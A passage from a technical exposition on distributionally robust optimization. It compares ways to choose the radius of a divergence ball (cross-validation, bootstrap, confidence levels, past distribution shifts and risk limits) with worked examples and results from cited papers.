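Each fold's model also has fewer training examples than the final one. If the ball guards against sampling error, its radius is $\delta = 2\rho/n$, and the modeller should carry over $\rho$ instead of $\delta$. With 2,000 examples and five folds, each fold's model trains on 1,600 examples, so a selected radius of 0.01 means $\rho=8$ and the final model needs a radius of 0.008. A radius that represents a change of population stays the same.

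Duchi and Namkoong measured curves of this kind on test data, though not to choose a radius. In the dog-breed experiment, where robust training also raised average accuracy, the spread of accuracy across breeds narrowed as the radius grew. Accuracy on the breeds with the lowest accuracy under average-loss training rose up to $\delta=20$ and then declined. A regression on crime rates in 2,118 communities did show a trade-off, with the median error rising slowly and the largest error falling as the radius grew.

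### Three selection rules

The curve in the previous section's squared-loss example is simple enough that we can compare selection rules exactly. Its ordinary risk is $16+16\delta$ and its sensitivity is $24-32\sqrt\delta$, for $\delta$ up to $0.5625$.

| Rule | User's input | Selected $\delta$ | Ordinary risk | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest worst-case risk | Evaluation radius 0.25 | 0.25 | 20.0 | 8.0 |
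| Least sensitivity within a budget | Ordinary risk at most 5% above its minimum | 0.05 | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| Bend of the curve | Grid up to 0.5625 | 0.141 | 18.25 | 12.0 |
| Bend of the curve | Grid up to 0.25 | 0.0625 | 17.0 | 16.0 |

To minimize worst-case risk, the user fixes an evaluation radius $\delta_{\text{eval}}$ and compares all the fitted models by $\hat R+\sqrt{\delta_{\text{eval}}}\,\hat S$. If any weight is negative at that radius, the exact worst-case risk should replace this sum. Comparing models at a fixed radius is the most direct rule for a user who knows how large a shift to expect.

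The budget rule is easier to explain to people who aren't used to working with divergences, but it still implies an exchange rate between the two terms. At the selected radius of 0.05, the user accepts about $\sqrt{0.05}\approx0.22$ more units of ordinary risk to remove the last unit of sensitivity. Anyone who finds that rate too high or too low should change the budget.

The bend is the point after which further protection seems to require a large sacrifice. It can be defined as the point on the curve furthest from the straight line between the curve's two ends. Here, this definition always selects a quarter of the largest radius on the grid (or of 0.5625, if the grid goes further), so the user's choice of grid determines the answer. A bend is more useful when the curve has a sharp corner, for example where one more step in the radius doubles the error rate of a large group.

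### Why the data cannot supply the evaluation radius

The evaluation radius cannot also be chosen by scoring each model at its own training radius. Worst-case risk can only rise or stay level as the ball grows, so the smallest radius would always be chosen. In the example above, the worst-case risk rises from 16 for the model trained at radius 0 to 24 for the one trained at 0.25, but only because the second model is evaluated over a larger ball, not because it is worse.

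When the evaluation radius is fixed, the result depends on the value chosen. At a radius of 0.01, classifier A has a worst-case error of 9.7% and classifier B has 9.9%, so A is better. At 0.05, B is better, with an error of 10.3% compared with 10.6% for A. More validation data would make all four figures more precise, but it wouldn't determine which radius is right. The evaluation radius has to come from a confidence level, a record of past shifts or a limit on acceptable risk, which the next section covers.

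Once the user has an evaluation radius, cross-validation can find the best training radius. In the squared-loss example, the two radii are equal because training and evaluation use the same loss and the calculation assumes unlimited data. They may differ with a surrogate loss, regularization or a small sample. Hu and colleagues trained and evaluated at the same radius, so their results do not show whether another training radius would have reduced the worst-case error on Satimage.

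### Minimizing average loss alone

The most common way to tune any setting is to choose the value with the lowest average held-out loss. This evaluates each model at radius zero, so lower sensitivity does not count in a model's favor. A robust model can be chosen only if it has a lower loss on the training distribution. As the previous section showed, any such gain is small, shrinks quickly with more data and in some problems does not exist.

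Cross-validation is a reasonable way to choose the radius if the ball is there to guard against sampling error. Kannan, Bayraksan and Luedtke (2020), in *Residuals-based distributionally robust optimization with covariate information*, used it to choose portfolios of ten assets whose returns depend partly on observable conditions. They tried 28 radii between 0 and 0.9 with five folds and kept the radius with the lowest average cost on the held-out data. In small samples, the robust portfolios with Wasserstein balls beat the non-robust ones in almost every setting. A ball in the Hellinger distance, which is an f-divergence, helped noticeably only when the number of observed conditions was large. In the simplest version of the procedure, the selected radius necessarily shrinks to zero as data accumulate, which is appropriate for sampling error but not for a lasting change in the population.

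One cross-validation procedure sometimes chose a radius that performed worse than using no robustness. This happened with all three types of ball tested, when the sample was large and the true relationship included squared terms that the linear model omitted. The procedure picks a portfolio for one set of conditions but tests it on returns from all the conditions in the held-out fold. This mismatch may explain the failure, because a second procedure, which estimates returns under the conditions the portfolio was picked for, did better in the same setting. That second procedure requires another regression on the held-out fold, which is difficult with few examples.

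### The bootstrap alternative

Gotoh and colleagues instead tune by both the mean and the variance, in their 2017 paper on calibration. Their setting $\gamma$ is the reciprocal of the penalty coefficient, as before, and zero means no robustness. They estimate the frontier by the *bootstrap*, which imitates new samples by drawing from the existing one:

1. Draw $n$ examples with replacement from the $n$ in the dataset.
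2. Fit a model to this new dataset at each value of $\gamma$.
3. Compute the mean and variance of each model's loss on the original dataset.
4. Repeat many times and average the means and variances for each $\gamma$.
5. Add the variance of the means across repetitions to the average variance.

They applied this to a logistic regression on 569 breast-cancer cases and to a portfolio of ten industry indices with only 50 months of data. The table compares robust solutions with average-loss training.

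| Problem | $\gamma$ | Change in mean performance | Change in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.2 | 1.1% better | 33% lower |
| Breast cancer | 0.4 | About the same | Almost 40% lower |
| Portfolio | 3 | 0.07% worse | 42% lower |

Tuning the cancer model by its mean selects 0.2 and misses the further reduction in variance at 0.4. Tuning the portfolio by its mean selects zero, so the investor gives up a 42% reduction in variance to avoid a 0.07% loss in expected utility. Gotoh and colleagues consider a portfolio setting between 2 and 5 reasonable and find that the trade-off is clearly unfavorable to robustness above 10.

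They then tested the portfolios on three later periods of 50 months. Greater robustness again lowered the variance and the mean. Although the market had presumably changed over those years, the robust portfolios did not earn a higher average utility than the non-robust one. A ball protects against the worst shift within it, but the shift that occurs may be much milder or of a different kind.

The bootstrap is less suitable for flexible models because, unlike cross-validation, it evaluates a model partly on its own training data. A bootstrap dataset contains on average about 63% of the original examples, so the evaluation in step 3 mostly uses examples the model was trained on. A network that memorizes them would appear to have low risk and low sensitivity at every radius.

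Gotoh and colleagues argue that the estimated frontier needs the right shape but not the right scale. They simulated an inventory problem with 10, 30 and 50 observations, and the shape became more accurate as the sample grew. But their comparison rescales the mean and the variance separately. The user needs to know how much mean performance they give up for a given reduction in variance, and two frontiers can differ in this even if they match after rescaling.

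Step 5 also adds the variance of the means across repetitions, which does not belong in the sensitivity term. This variance measures how much the fitted model depends on the sample. It matters to someone planning to collect new data and refit, but the worst-case risk of an existing model depends only on the spread of that model's own losses. To estimate group-level sensitivity, the analyst should omit step 5 and use the variance of group risks in step 3.

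### Noise in the sensitivity estimate

Small groups make the sensitivity hard to estimate. Suppose the validation data contain 2,000 examples in the usual shares, so groups 1, 2 and 3 have 1,200, 600 and 200 examples. Classifier A's error rate of 30% in group 3 then has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.3\times0.7/200}$, or 3.2 percentage points.

As with the randomly formed groups earlier, this noise also raises the estimated sensitivity on average. Let $v_s$ be the variance of the loss within group $s$ and $n$ the total number of held-out examples. If each group has its expected number of examples, the average value of the estimated variance $\hat V=\hat S^2$ is

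$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V]=V+\frac1n\sum_s(1-p_s)\,v_s .$$

The factor $1-p_s$ appears because noise in a group's risk also moves the overall mean, which cancels part of its effect. For error rates, $v_s=R_s(1-R_s)$, so the extra term for A is

$$\frac{0.4\times0.0475+0.7\times0.09+0.9\times0.21}{2000}\approx0.00014 .$$

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| True variance of group errors | 0.0054 | 0.00086 |
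| Average increase from noise | 0.00014 | 0.00011 |
| True sensitivity | 7.35 points | 2.94 points |
| Sensitivity including the increase | 7.44 points | 3.13 points |
| Standard error of estimated sensitivity | 0.95 points | 0.82 points |

The increase is 2.5% of the true variance for A but 13% for B. Noise therefore makes the more robust classifier look less robust than it is, which leads the analyst to choose too small a training radius.

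The correction is to subtract an estimate of the extra term:

$$\hat V_{\text{corrected}}=\max\left\{0,\ \sum_s\hat p_s(\hat R_s-\hat R)^2-\sum_s\hat p_s(1-\hat p_s)\frac{\hat R_s(1-\hat R_s)}{n_s-1}\right\},$$

where $n_s$ is the number of held-out examples in group $s$. For a loss other than the error rate, replace the fraction with the group's sample variance divided by $n_s$. The maximum with zero covers cases in which the groups differ less than chance alone would predict.

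The bias is also why step 4 pools losses across folds. Computing the sensitivity separately in each of five folds of 400 examples would make the extra term five times as large, and B's sensitivity would appear to be about 3.8 points instead of 2.9. Pooling has the smaller drawback of averaging the group risks of five different models, which can hide a weakness that affects different groups in different models.

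The dog-breed results contain the same kind of noise. Duchi and Namkoong had about 70 test images for each breed. At 38% accuracy, chance alone would give the measured breed accuracies a standard deviation of nearly six percentage points.

The correction removes the bias but not the random error, which is much larger here. Most of A's standard error of 0.95 points comes from group 3, so adding examples from that group would help most. Another 600 would cut the standard error to about 0.5 points. The modeller should then still use the original population shares in the formulas, not those of the enlarged validation set.

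The difference in ordinary risk between A and B is also uncertain. It is only 0.6 points, and its standard error is 0.45 points if one is right and the other wrong on 4% of examples. B overtakes A at a radius of 0.0185, but that radius rises to about 0.057 if the difference is one standard error larger and falls to about 0.001 if it is one standard error smaller. The range is this wide because the radius depends on the square of the difference.

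Searching a grid introduces another bias. The model with the lowest estimated worst-case risk probably ranks first partly by chance, so its estimate is too low on average. The user needs a separate test set to evaluate the selected model without this bias.

### Folds that differ on purpose

Random folds differ only by chance, so Duchi and Namkoong recommend building validation sets that differ systematically, so that variation within the data can serve as a proxy for a future shift. For a regression, they sort the examples by outcome and divide them into five equal groups. They use 80% of each group for training and the rest for validation. They score each model by its highest average loss across the five validation sets, then choose the radius and divergence with the lowest score.

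This method needs no group labels, but it assumes that outcomes are a useful guide to the groups that matter. Because the training set still contains every outcome group in its usual proportion, the method tests whether a model performs poorly on part of the existing population, not whether it can handle an unfamiliar one.

If the modeller has a small extra dataset from a population on which the model does worse than average, Duchi and Namkoong suggest tuning on that instead. They tested both ideas in simulated regressions with 1,000 training examples:

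- In the hidden-minority problem described earlier, sorting by outcome selected a model with lower loss on the minority and only slightly higher average loss.
- In a second simulation, the true coefficients changed gradually with a hidden variable $G$ between 0 and 1. Tuning on 100 extra examples with $G=0.5$ gave good results at $G=0$ with little average loss, while sorting by outcome was somewhat conservative.

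In Duchi and Namkoong's simulation, about 7% of training examples have $G$ below 0.1, so the data contain many cases similar to the group with $G=0$. They point out that $G=0$ itself never appears in the training data, but this is true of any exact value of a continuous variable. The simulation therefore does not show that the method works for a group unlike any in the training set.

Duchi and Namkoong also mention grouping examples by their loss. With error rates, this would only separate correct answers from errors, so the worst group for any imperfect classifier would contain only errors. They describe their methods as heuristics and regard the right choice of divergence and radius as an open question.

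### Groups missing from the validation data

A group with no validation examples contributes nothing to either estimate. If group 3 is missing, the measured error rate is 6.7% for A and 8.7% for B, and neither exceeds 10% in any remaining group. A then looks at least as good as B at every evaluation radius, although A errs on 30% of the missing group and B on 18%.

Splitting each group separately across the folds prevents an accidental gap, but the error estimate for a small group is still noisy. The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 training images, so each of five folds would contain about 11. At an error rate of 30%, the standard error within one fold would be about 14 percentage points. Pooling the folds reduces it to about 6 points, which is still too high to distinguish most neighbouring radii.

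When a group may be missing from the training data, a stricter test is to leave out each known group in turn, train on the rest, and evaluate the model on the omitted group. The results show how well each radius works on an unseen group, provided that future groups resemble the omitted ones. If no radius helps, the modeller needs different data or features.

Zhai and colleagues found that missing labels cause a similar problem when selecting models for DORO. Labeling a few thousand validation examples may therefore help more than using a finer grid.

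### Rare, severe losses

Reweighting individual examples requires no groups and can work with a continuous loss, but it tends to underestimate the worst-case risk. The dual formula expresses this risk as a minimum over two numbers, $\lambda$ and $c$. The sample formula equals the true worst-case risk on average when $\lambda$ and $c$ are fixed at their best values for the true distribution. Choosing them to minimize the sample formula can't give a higher value, so noise lowers the example-level estimate on average, whereas it raises the group-level one.

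Duchi and Namkoong bound the error of this estimate for a fixed model with bounded losses. For chi-square, the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, apart from a logarithmic factor. The worst-case risk can be harder to estimate under divergences that allow more weight on rare cases. With the Cressie–Read divergence at $c=1.5$, the rate is $n^{-1/3}$, so halving the error takes eight times as many examples. They prove that no estimator can achieve a better rate in general, because the worst-case risk may depend on events that the sample rarely contains.

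These results describe rates but don't provide usable error bars. With 2,000 examples and $\delta=0.5$, the bound that holds with 90% probability allows an error almost nine times the range of the loss.

The downward bias is easiest to see in *entropic risk*, $\tfrac1\alpha\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\alpha\ell}]$, which is the KL worst-case risk in penalty form with $\lambda=1/\alpha$. Suppose a model has a loss of 10 on 1% of examples and zero on the rest. At $\alpha=1$, its entropic risk is 5.4. A safer model with a loss of 4.5 on every example has an entropic risk of 4.5 and is the better choice. But 37% of validation sets with 100 examples contain none of the first model's high losses. On those sets, its estimated entropic risk is zero, so the analyst chooses it.

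Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024), in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*, prove that ordinary $K$-fold cross-validation underestimates entropic risk on average at every radius. The bias tends to be greatest for the least protected decisions, which have the most severe losses, so cross-validation favours a radius that is too small. Their remedy adds a correction for each radius:

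1. Collect the losses from all the omitted folds.
2. Fit a smooth distribution to them, taking particular care with the high losses.
3. Draw many samples from this distribution and compute the entropic risk of each.
4. Take the median amount by which these values fall below the fitted distribution's own entropic risk, and add it to the cross-validated estimate.

The second step matters because a standard maximum-likelihood fit still underestimates the risk. Sadana and colleagues propose two other ways to fit the distribution. The first chooses a distribution whose samples reproduce the variation in entropic risk between subsets of the data. The second fits the largest losses in each subset.

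The method was tested on an insurer that sets premiums and coverage for five households with correlated losses. The test used five folds and 20 candidate radii, and the results were checked on a million new loss scenarios. Ordinary cross-validation usually chose far too small a radius. Both corrected versions chose radii close to the one that minimized risk on the new scenarios, and gave the insurer lower risk than ordinary cross-validation at every sample size.

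The experiment used a Wasserstein ball, but the bias comes from how Sadana and colleagues measure risk on the validation data, so it would also affect an f-divergence ball evaluated the same way. The insurance losses are an extreme case because, for one fully insured household, $e^{\alpha\ell}$ has infinite variance, which violates an assumption of the paper's theorems. With bounded losses and a moderate $\alpha$, the bias should be much smaller.

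Simpler corrections did not solve the problem. Sadana and colleagues compared several of them on three projects of increasing risk, using 10,000 examples each time. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which omits one example at a time, overestimated the risk on average but underestimated it in more than three quarters of the trials. A formula that Iyengar and colleagues published in 2023 to correct optimistic estimates without refitting also underestimated the risk of the two riskier projects. Its correction is proportional to the sample variance of $e^{\alpha\ell}$, which is small if the sample contains no severe losses. The formula therefore adds very little when the estimate needs the largest correction.

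## Setting the radius from confidence levels, past shifts or a risk limit

The user can set the evaluation radius that cross-validation needs from a confidence level, the size of past shifts, or the highest risk they will accept. For classifier A and a sample of 2,000 examples, the calculations below give radii of about 0.002, 0.12 and 0.67, respectively.

### The sensitivity term as an error bar

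Suppose the radius is $\delta=q/n$, where $n$ is the sample size and $q$ is a constant. The chi-square split on the sample then becomes

$$\hat R+\sqrt{\delta\hat V}=\hat R+\sqrt q\,\sqrt{\hat V/n}.$$

The last factor is the standard error of the mean loss, so the worst-case risk is the mean loss plus $\sqrt q$ standard errors. The 95% point of the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, the distribution of a squared standard normal variable, is 3.84. Setting $q=3.84$ gives the mean plus 1.96 standard errors, the upper end of an ordinary 95% confidence interval. A radius of $\rho/n$ in Duchi and Namkoong's convention gives $\sqrt{2\rho}$ standard errors.

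For classifier A and 2,000 examples, the radius is 0.0019 and the standard error is 0.64 percentage points. If the adversary can reweight single examples, the worst-case error is 10.3%. If it can change only the groups' shares, the sensitivity term is 0.32 points, because the term then reflects chance variation in the mix of groups but not chance errors within them. A ball meant to serve as an error bar must therefore allow single examples to be reweighted.

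### Covering the distribution or bounding the risk

Many papers use a stricter standard and choose a ball that contains the true distribution with 95% probability. When the ball contains it, every model's worst-case risk is at least as high as its risk under the true distribution. If the data fall into $k$ categories, $n$ times the chi-square divergence of the true distribution from the sample has approximately a chi-square distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. The 95% point is 9.5 for five categories and 30.1 for twenty, so the sensitivity term grows to 3.1 and 5.5 standard errors, respectively.

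Gotoh and colleagues object that such a calibration is "open loop", meaning that the modeller picks a confidence level of 90%, 95% or 99% without looking at the data or the objective. They see no reason why these levels should perform well on new data. In their portfolio problem, the conventional levels gave solutions at the conservative end of the frontier.

Part of this conservatism is avoidable. In *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Lam (2016) simulated a shop that orders 30 items and estimates its expected loss from 30 demand figures. The ball used the empirical-likelihood divergence, whose generator $-\log t+t-1$ has $f''(1)=1$ instead of 2, so the radius is half as large, $q/(2n)$. Lam repeated the experiment 1,000 times and checked how often the true expected loss lay between the lowest and highest expected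 losses over the ball.

With $k-1$ degrees of freedom, the interval contained the true value in 99.6% of trials when demand had five possible values, and in every trial when it had ten or more. With one degree of freedom, it contained the true value in close to the intended 95% of trials. Lam explains that the degrees of freedom count the quantities to be estimated. Covering the whole distribution requires estimating $k-1$ shares, while the shop needs to estimate only one number.

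With five categories and a large sample, the smaller ball contains the true distribution only about 57% of the time. With continuous data it never does, because reweighting a finite sample can't reproduce a continuous distribution. The bound is still valid because it requires only that some distribution in the ball has an expected loss at least as high as the true expected loss.

A modeller who does want to cover the whole distribution can use the exact probability instead of the large-sample approximation. Balsubramani (2026), in *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events*, computed it for three to five categories and samples of 10 to 80. The paper calls the set a relative-entropy ball, but it uses the divergence of the sample from the population. In the notation used here, that is KL with its two distributions swapped, the same divergence as Lam's.

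At $n=10$, with four or five equally likely categories, the ball with the approximate radius contained the true distribution only 92% of the time. By $n=80$ its coverage was within one percent of the exact value. The method of types, a classical counting argument, gives a radius with a guarantee at every sample size, but that radius was 2.5 to 5.5 times the exact one. For three categories and 80 examples, the approximate radius is 0.037 and the guaranteed one is 0.20. An exact radius removes this excess, but the resulting bound on a single expected loss is still wider than Lam's.

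The shape of a set can also make its radius needlessly large. Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, start from a model that predicts a distribution of outcomes. They use held-out data to find where the model assigns too much or too little probability, then apply the correction to every distribution in the set. The corrected set needs a smaller radius to contain the true distribution. Their guarantees are for optimal-transport balls, where distributions can differ by moving outcomes to new values, so they don't carry over to f-divergence balls.

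These improvements make a 95% bound tighter or more accurate, but they don't answer the whole objection. In training, the radius also sets the weight on sensitivity relative to ordinary risk, $\sqrt{q/n}$, and choosing a 95% level doesn't ensure that this is the weight the user wants.

### Guarantees for a trained model

An error bar of 1.96 standard errors is valid only for a model chosen in advance. For a trained model, the bound must hold for every model that training might pick. Lam allows for this with a larger $q$, based on the highest value that a chi-square statistic reaches across all candidate models.

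Duchi and Namkoong prove a guarantee for finite samples. Suppose there are $N$ candidate models, with losses in an interval of length $M$. Choose a number $t\ge\log12$, and let the sample size be at least $8M^2/t$ and the radius at least $18t/n$. With probability at least $1-2(3N+1)e^{-t}$, the robustly trained model $\hat\theta$ then satisfies

$$R(\hat\theta)\le\hat R_\delta(\hat\theta)+\tfrac{11}{6}M\delta .$$

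This is a certificate, because the modeller can compute the right-hand side from the sample. With the same probability,

$$R(\hat\theta)\le\min_\theta\left\{R(\theta)+2\sqrt{\delta V(\theta)}\right\}+\tfrac{19}{6}M\delta .$$

This bias-variance bound compares the trained model with every candidate. It is strongest when some candidate has both low risk and low variance. For an infinite collection, $N$ becomes the number of models needed to approximate all the others, and both bounds gain a small term for the approximation error.

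The constants are large. Even for a single model with losses between 0 and 1, 95% confidence requires $t\approx5.1$. With 1,000 examples, the radius is then 0.091 and the sensitivity term is 9.6 standard errors. The certificate adds another 0.17, which is too much for a classifier with an error rate of 9%. With a million candidates, the radius would be about 3.7 times as large.

Duchi and Namkoong construct a case in which robust training clearly does better than average-loss training. The task is to estimate the median of a variable that is 0 with probability $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the sample size, and otherwise $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability. The loss is $|\theta-x|-|x|$. The best answer, $\theta=0$, has zero loss on every example, so its loss has no variance. For $n\ge 20$, average-loss training returns $-1$ or $1$ with probability at least 8.8%, and either answer has an excess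 risk of $1/\sqrt n$. Robust training with $\rho=3\log n$ has an excess risk of at most $45\log n/n$ with high probability.

They call the example contrived. The guaranteed bound falls below $1/\sqrt n$ only when the sample size $n$ exceeds about 330,000. Lam's later impossibility theorem does not apply because it requires a smooth problem, and this loss has kinks.

They also ran a simulation with 50 parameters in which they set the radius for 95% confidence. Their formula is

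$$\rho=\log\frac{2}{0.05}+50\log(2nDL),$$

where $D$ is the diameter of the set of allowed parameters and $L$ limits how fast the loss can change. In the version with noise of size 1, this gives $\delta\approx12$ for 100 examples and $\delta\approx0.17$ for 10,000. Almost all of it comes from the number of parameters, not from the confidence level.

The bound held in every trial. The formula sets $\rho$ to $t$, although the theorem requires at least $9t$. With 100 examples, robust training cut the average excess risk from 0.042 to 0.008. The best model had no variance, as in the median example, and Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge that this favours their method.

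Their test on real data did not use a confidence level. The task was to predict whether an HIV enzyme cuts a protein at a given point. The enzyme cut 1,360 of the 6,590 examples. For each of 50 random splits, they trained linear classifiers on nine tenths of the data and tested them on the rest. The table gives test error rates in percent, with the radii converted to the scale used here.

| Radius $\delta$ | All examples | Cut (rare) | Not cut (common) |
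|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4 | 18.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.034 | 5.9 | 17.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.34 | 5.9 | 16.3 | 3.2 |
| 3.4 | 5.7 | 14.7 | 3.3 |

Robust training reduced errors on the rare class by about a fifth and left errors on the common one almost unchanged. The average logistic loss on test data rose from 0.17 to 0.30, and Duchi and Namkoong could not explain why the error rate fell while the loss rose. By the simple formula, even the smallest positive radius corresponds to 14 standard errors, and the largest corresponds to 141. The experiment therefore supports trying a range of radii, but not setting the radius by a confidence level.

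### Why a confidence level does not cover a shift

With 2,000 examples, the 95% bound on classifier A's error rate was 10.3%. If group 3 later grows from 10% to 20% of the population and group 1 shrinks from 60% to 50%, A's error rate becomes $0.5\times5+0.3\times10+0.2\times30=11.5\%$. With 20,000 examples the bound would be 9.4%, but the error rate after the shift would still be 11.5%.

A radius that stays fixed as data accumulate makes little sense as protection against sampling error. Balsubramani cites a result for the swapped KL ball in which the radius is the exponential rate at which the chance of underestimating the true risk must decay as the sample grows. With a radius of 0.01 and $n$ examples, that chance is roughly $e^{-0.01n}$, or about 0.00005 for 1,000 examples and $10^{-44}$ for 10,000. This is far more confidence than anyone needs about sampling error, so only a real distribution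 shift can justify a fixed radius.

The theory for balls of fixed radius does not determine what the radius should be. In *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning*, Zhou and Liu (2026) bound the difference between the trained model's worst-case risk and the lowest possible worst-case risk. For the chi-square divergence, the bound shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, so halving it takes 16 times as many examples.

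### Measuring past shifts

One way to choose a fixed radius is to measure how much the population has changed before. The calculation needs only the groups' shares at two dates, not labels or losses. For the move from 60/30/10 to 50/30/20, the chi-square divergence is

$$\frac{(0.5-0.6)^2}{0.6}+\frac{(0.3-0.3)^2}{0.3}+\frac{(0.2-0.1)^2}{0.1}=0.117 .$$

At this radius, A's worst-case error is 11.51%, almost equal to its actual error of 11.5% after the shift. For B, both figures are 10.6%. The shift was almost the worst possible for its size because it moved people from the group with the lowest error to the group with the highest.

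Other shifts of the same size can be harmless. A move from 60/30/10 to 70/30/0 also has a divergence of 0.117, but it lowers A's error to 6.5%. The radius limits the size of a shift but not its direction, so a ball based on past shifts also protects against directions that have never occurred, which may be prudent or wasteful. Comparing each model's worst-case risk with its risk on the past mixtures shows how much of the worst case comes from unfamiliar directions.

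The time between the two dates should match the time between collecting the training data and using the model. Suppose the shares moved in two equal yearly steps, from 60/30/10 to 55/30/15, then to 50/30/20. The first step has a divergence of 0.029, a quarter of the total, because the divergence depends on squared changes. A modeller who measured one year's shift but used the model for two years would choose a radius that was much too small.

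A short record also gives little information about extreme shifts. If past and future shifts are independent and come from the same distribution, the next one exceeds the largest of $m$ earlier ones with probability $1/(m+1)$. This probability is 17% with five past shifts, and reducing it to 5% takes 19, which few organizations have. A steady trend or a sudden crisis would also break the assumption. However, adding a margin to the radius has a fairly small effect on the sensitivity term, which rises by only 41% when the radius doubles.

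Sampling noise makes shifts look larger than they are. If the population has not changed, two samples of sizes $n_1$ and $n_2$ with $k$ groups still differ by an average of about

$$(k-1)\left(\frac1{n_1}+\frac1{n_2}\right).$$

For three groups and 500 examples at each date, this is 0.008, which is small compared with 0.117. For 100 groups and 1,000 examples at each date, it is about 0.2, which is larger than the real shift above. The modeller should subtract this amount or merge the smallest groups.

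Small groups can also dominate a real shift. A group that grows from 0.1% to 1.1% of the population contributes 0.1 to the divergence, as much as group 3 does when it doubles from 10% to 20%. No radius covers a shift that adds a group absent at the earlier date.

Changes within groups can't be detected from changes in the groups' shares. If some labels are available from the later date, the modeller can check for changes within groups by comparing the model's actual error with the error predicted from the new shares. Suppose A's predicted error was 11.5%, but its actual error after the shift was 13%. If the extra 1.5 points exceed sampling error, they must come from changes within the groups, and a larger group-level radius would be the wrong way to account for them.

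### Starting from a risk limit

Users often know what error rate they can tolerate but have no idea what a divergence of 0.1 means. They can then solve the split for the radius. A model with ordinary risk $R$ and sensitivity $S$ reaches a limit $L$ at

$$\delta_L=\left(\frac{L-R}{S}\right)^2 .$$

For a limit of 15%, this gives radii of $(6/7.35)^2=0.67$ for classifier A and $(5.4/2.94)^2=3.375$ for B. In the corresponding mixtures, A reaches 15% when the three groups are equally common, while B reaches it only when group 1 has disappeared and group 3 makes up 62.5% of the population. A's radius is about six times the past shift of 0.117, and B's is about 29 times.

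Which classifier tolerates the larger shift depends on the risk limit. At a limit of 10%, both fail at the crossover radius of 0.0185. At any stricter limit, A tolerates the larger shift, and below 9.6% B fails without any shift. If the limit is at least as high as a model's error in its worst group (30% for A, 18% for B), no change in the groups' shares can push that model's error above the limit.

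Where the simple formula is no longer exact, it understates the largest radius that keeps a model's worst-case risk within the limit. For a limit of 25%, it gives 4.74 for A, while De Bock's formula gives 4.83. For any divergence, the modeller can find the radius by bisection, since worst-case risk never falls as the ball grows. With KL, the radii for a 15% limit are 0.23 for A and 0.95 for B.

Error in the estimated sensitivity carries over to the estimated radius. With 2,000 validation examples, A's sensitivity had a standard error of 0.95 points. Changing the sensitivity by one standard error in either direction, with the ordinary risk unchanged, puts the radius at which A reaches 15% between 0.52 and 0.88.

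Namkoong, Ma and Glynn define a system's stability as the smallest shift that makes its performance unacceptable. Gupta and Rothenhäusler apply the same idea to statistical conclusions, using the smallest shift, measured by KL divergence, that could reduce an estimated effect to zero. Like the calculation for A and B, both measures evaluate a system or estimate that already exists.

Training can use a risk limit too. In what Gotoh and colleagues call *satisficing*, the user sets a target, and the method finds the decision that meets it in the worst case over the largest possible ball. Calibration by confidence instead fixes the size of the ball and optimizes the worst-case result. When the chi-square split is exact, satisficing selects the model with the highest ratio $(L-R)/S$, the gap between the limit and the ordinary risk divided by the sensitivity.

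In the squared-loss example from the section on accuracy and robustness, the average-loss model has a risk of 16 and a sensitivity of 24. Its worst-case risk reaches a limit of 20 at a radius of 0.028. Satisficing chooses a model with an ordinary risk of 16.6, which reaches the same limit at a radius of 0.036. The user accepts 3.6% more ordinary risk to tolerate a shift about 30% larger in divergence.

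When the risk limit is loose, satisficing can raise ordinary risk to provide protection the user doesn't need, because it enlarges the ball as far as the limit allows. In the same example, a limit of 24 leads it to select a model with an ordinary risk of 20. A limit of 25 leads it to select the model whose two losses both equal 25, even if the user doesn't need protection against every possible mixture. Once the tolerated radius comfortably exceeds the shifts the user expects, it is better to stop enlarging the ball and, among the models that meet the limit at that radius, choose the one with the lowest ordinary risk.

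### Comparing the methods

The methods can be combined. For example, past shifts can set the evaluation radius for cross-validation, and a risk limit can show how much margin the chosen model has.

| Method | Data needed | Question answered | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation on average loss | Held-out examples | Which training radius gives the lowest ordinary risk? | Selects little or no robustness |
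| Cross-validation at a fixed evaluation radius | Held-out examples, usually with group labels, and the evaluation radius | Which training radius gives the lowest worst-case risk? | Noise in small groups hides the differences between radii |
| Confidence level | One sample and, for a trained model, a measure of how many models training could choose | How far could the true risk exceed the sample's mean loss by chance? | The population changes, or the ball covers far more than the risk requires |
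| Past shifts | Group shares at several earlier dates | How large a change in the mix of groups has occurred before? | The next change is larger, or happens within groups |
| Risk limit | Estimated risk of each group and an acceptable limit | How large a shift can the model withstand? | The answer doesn't show how likely such a shift is, and a loose limit sacrifices accuracy |
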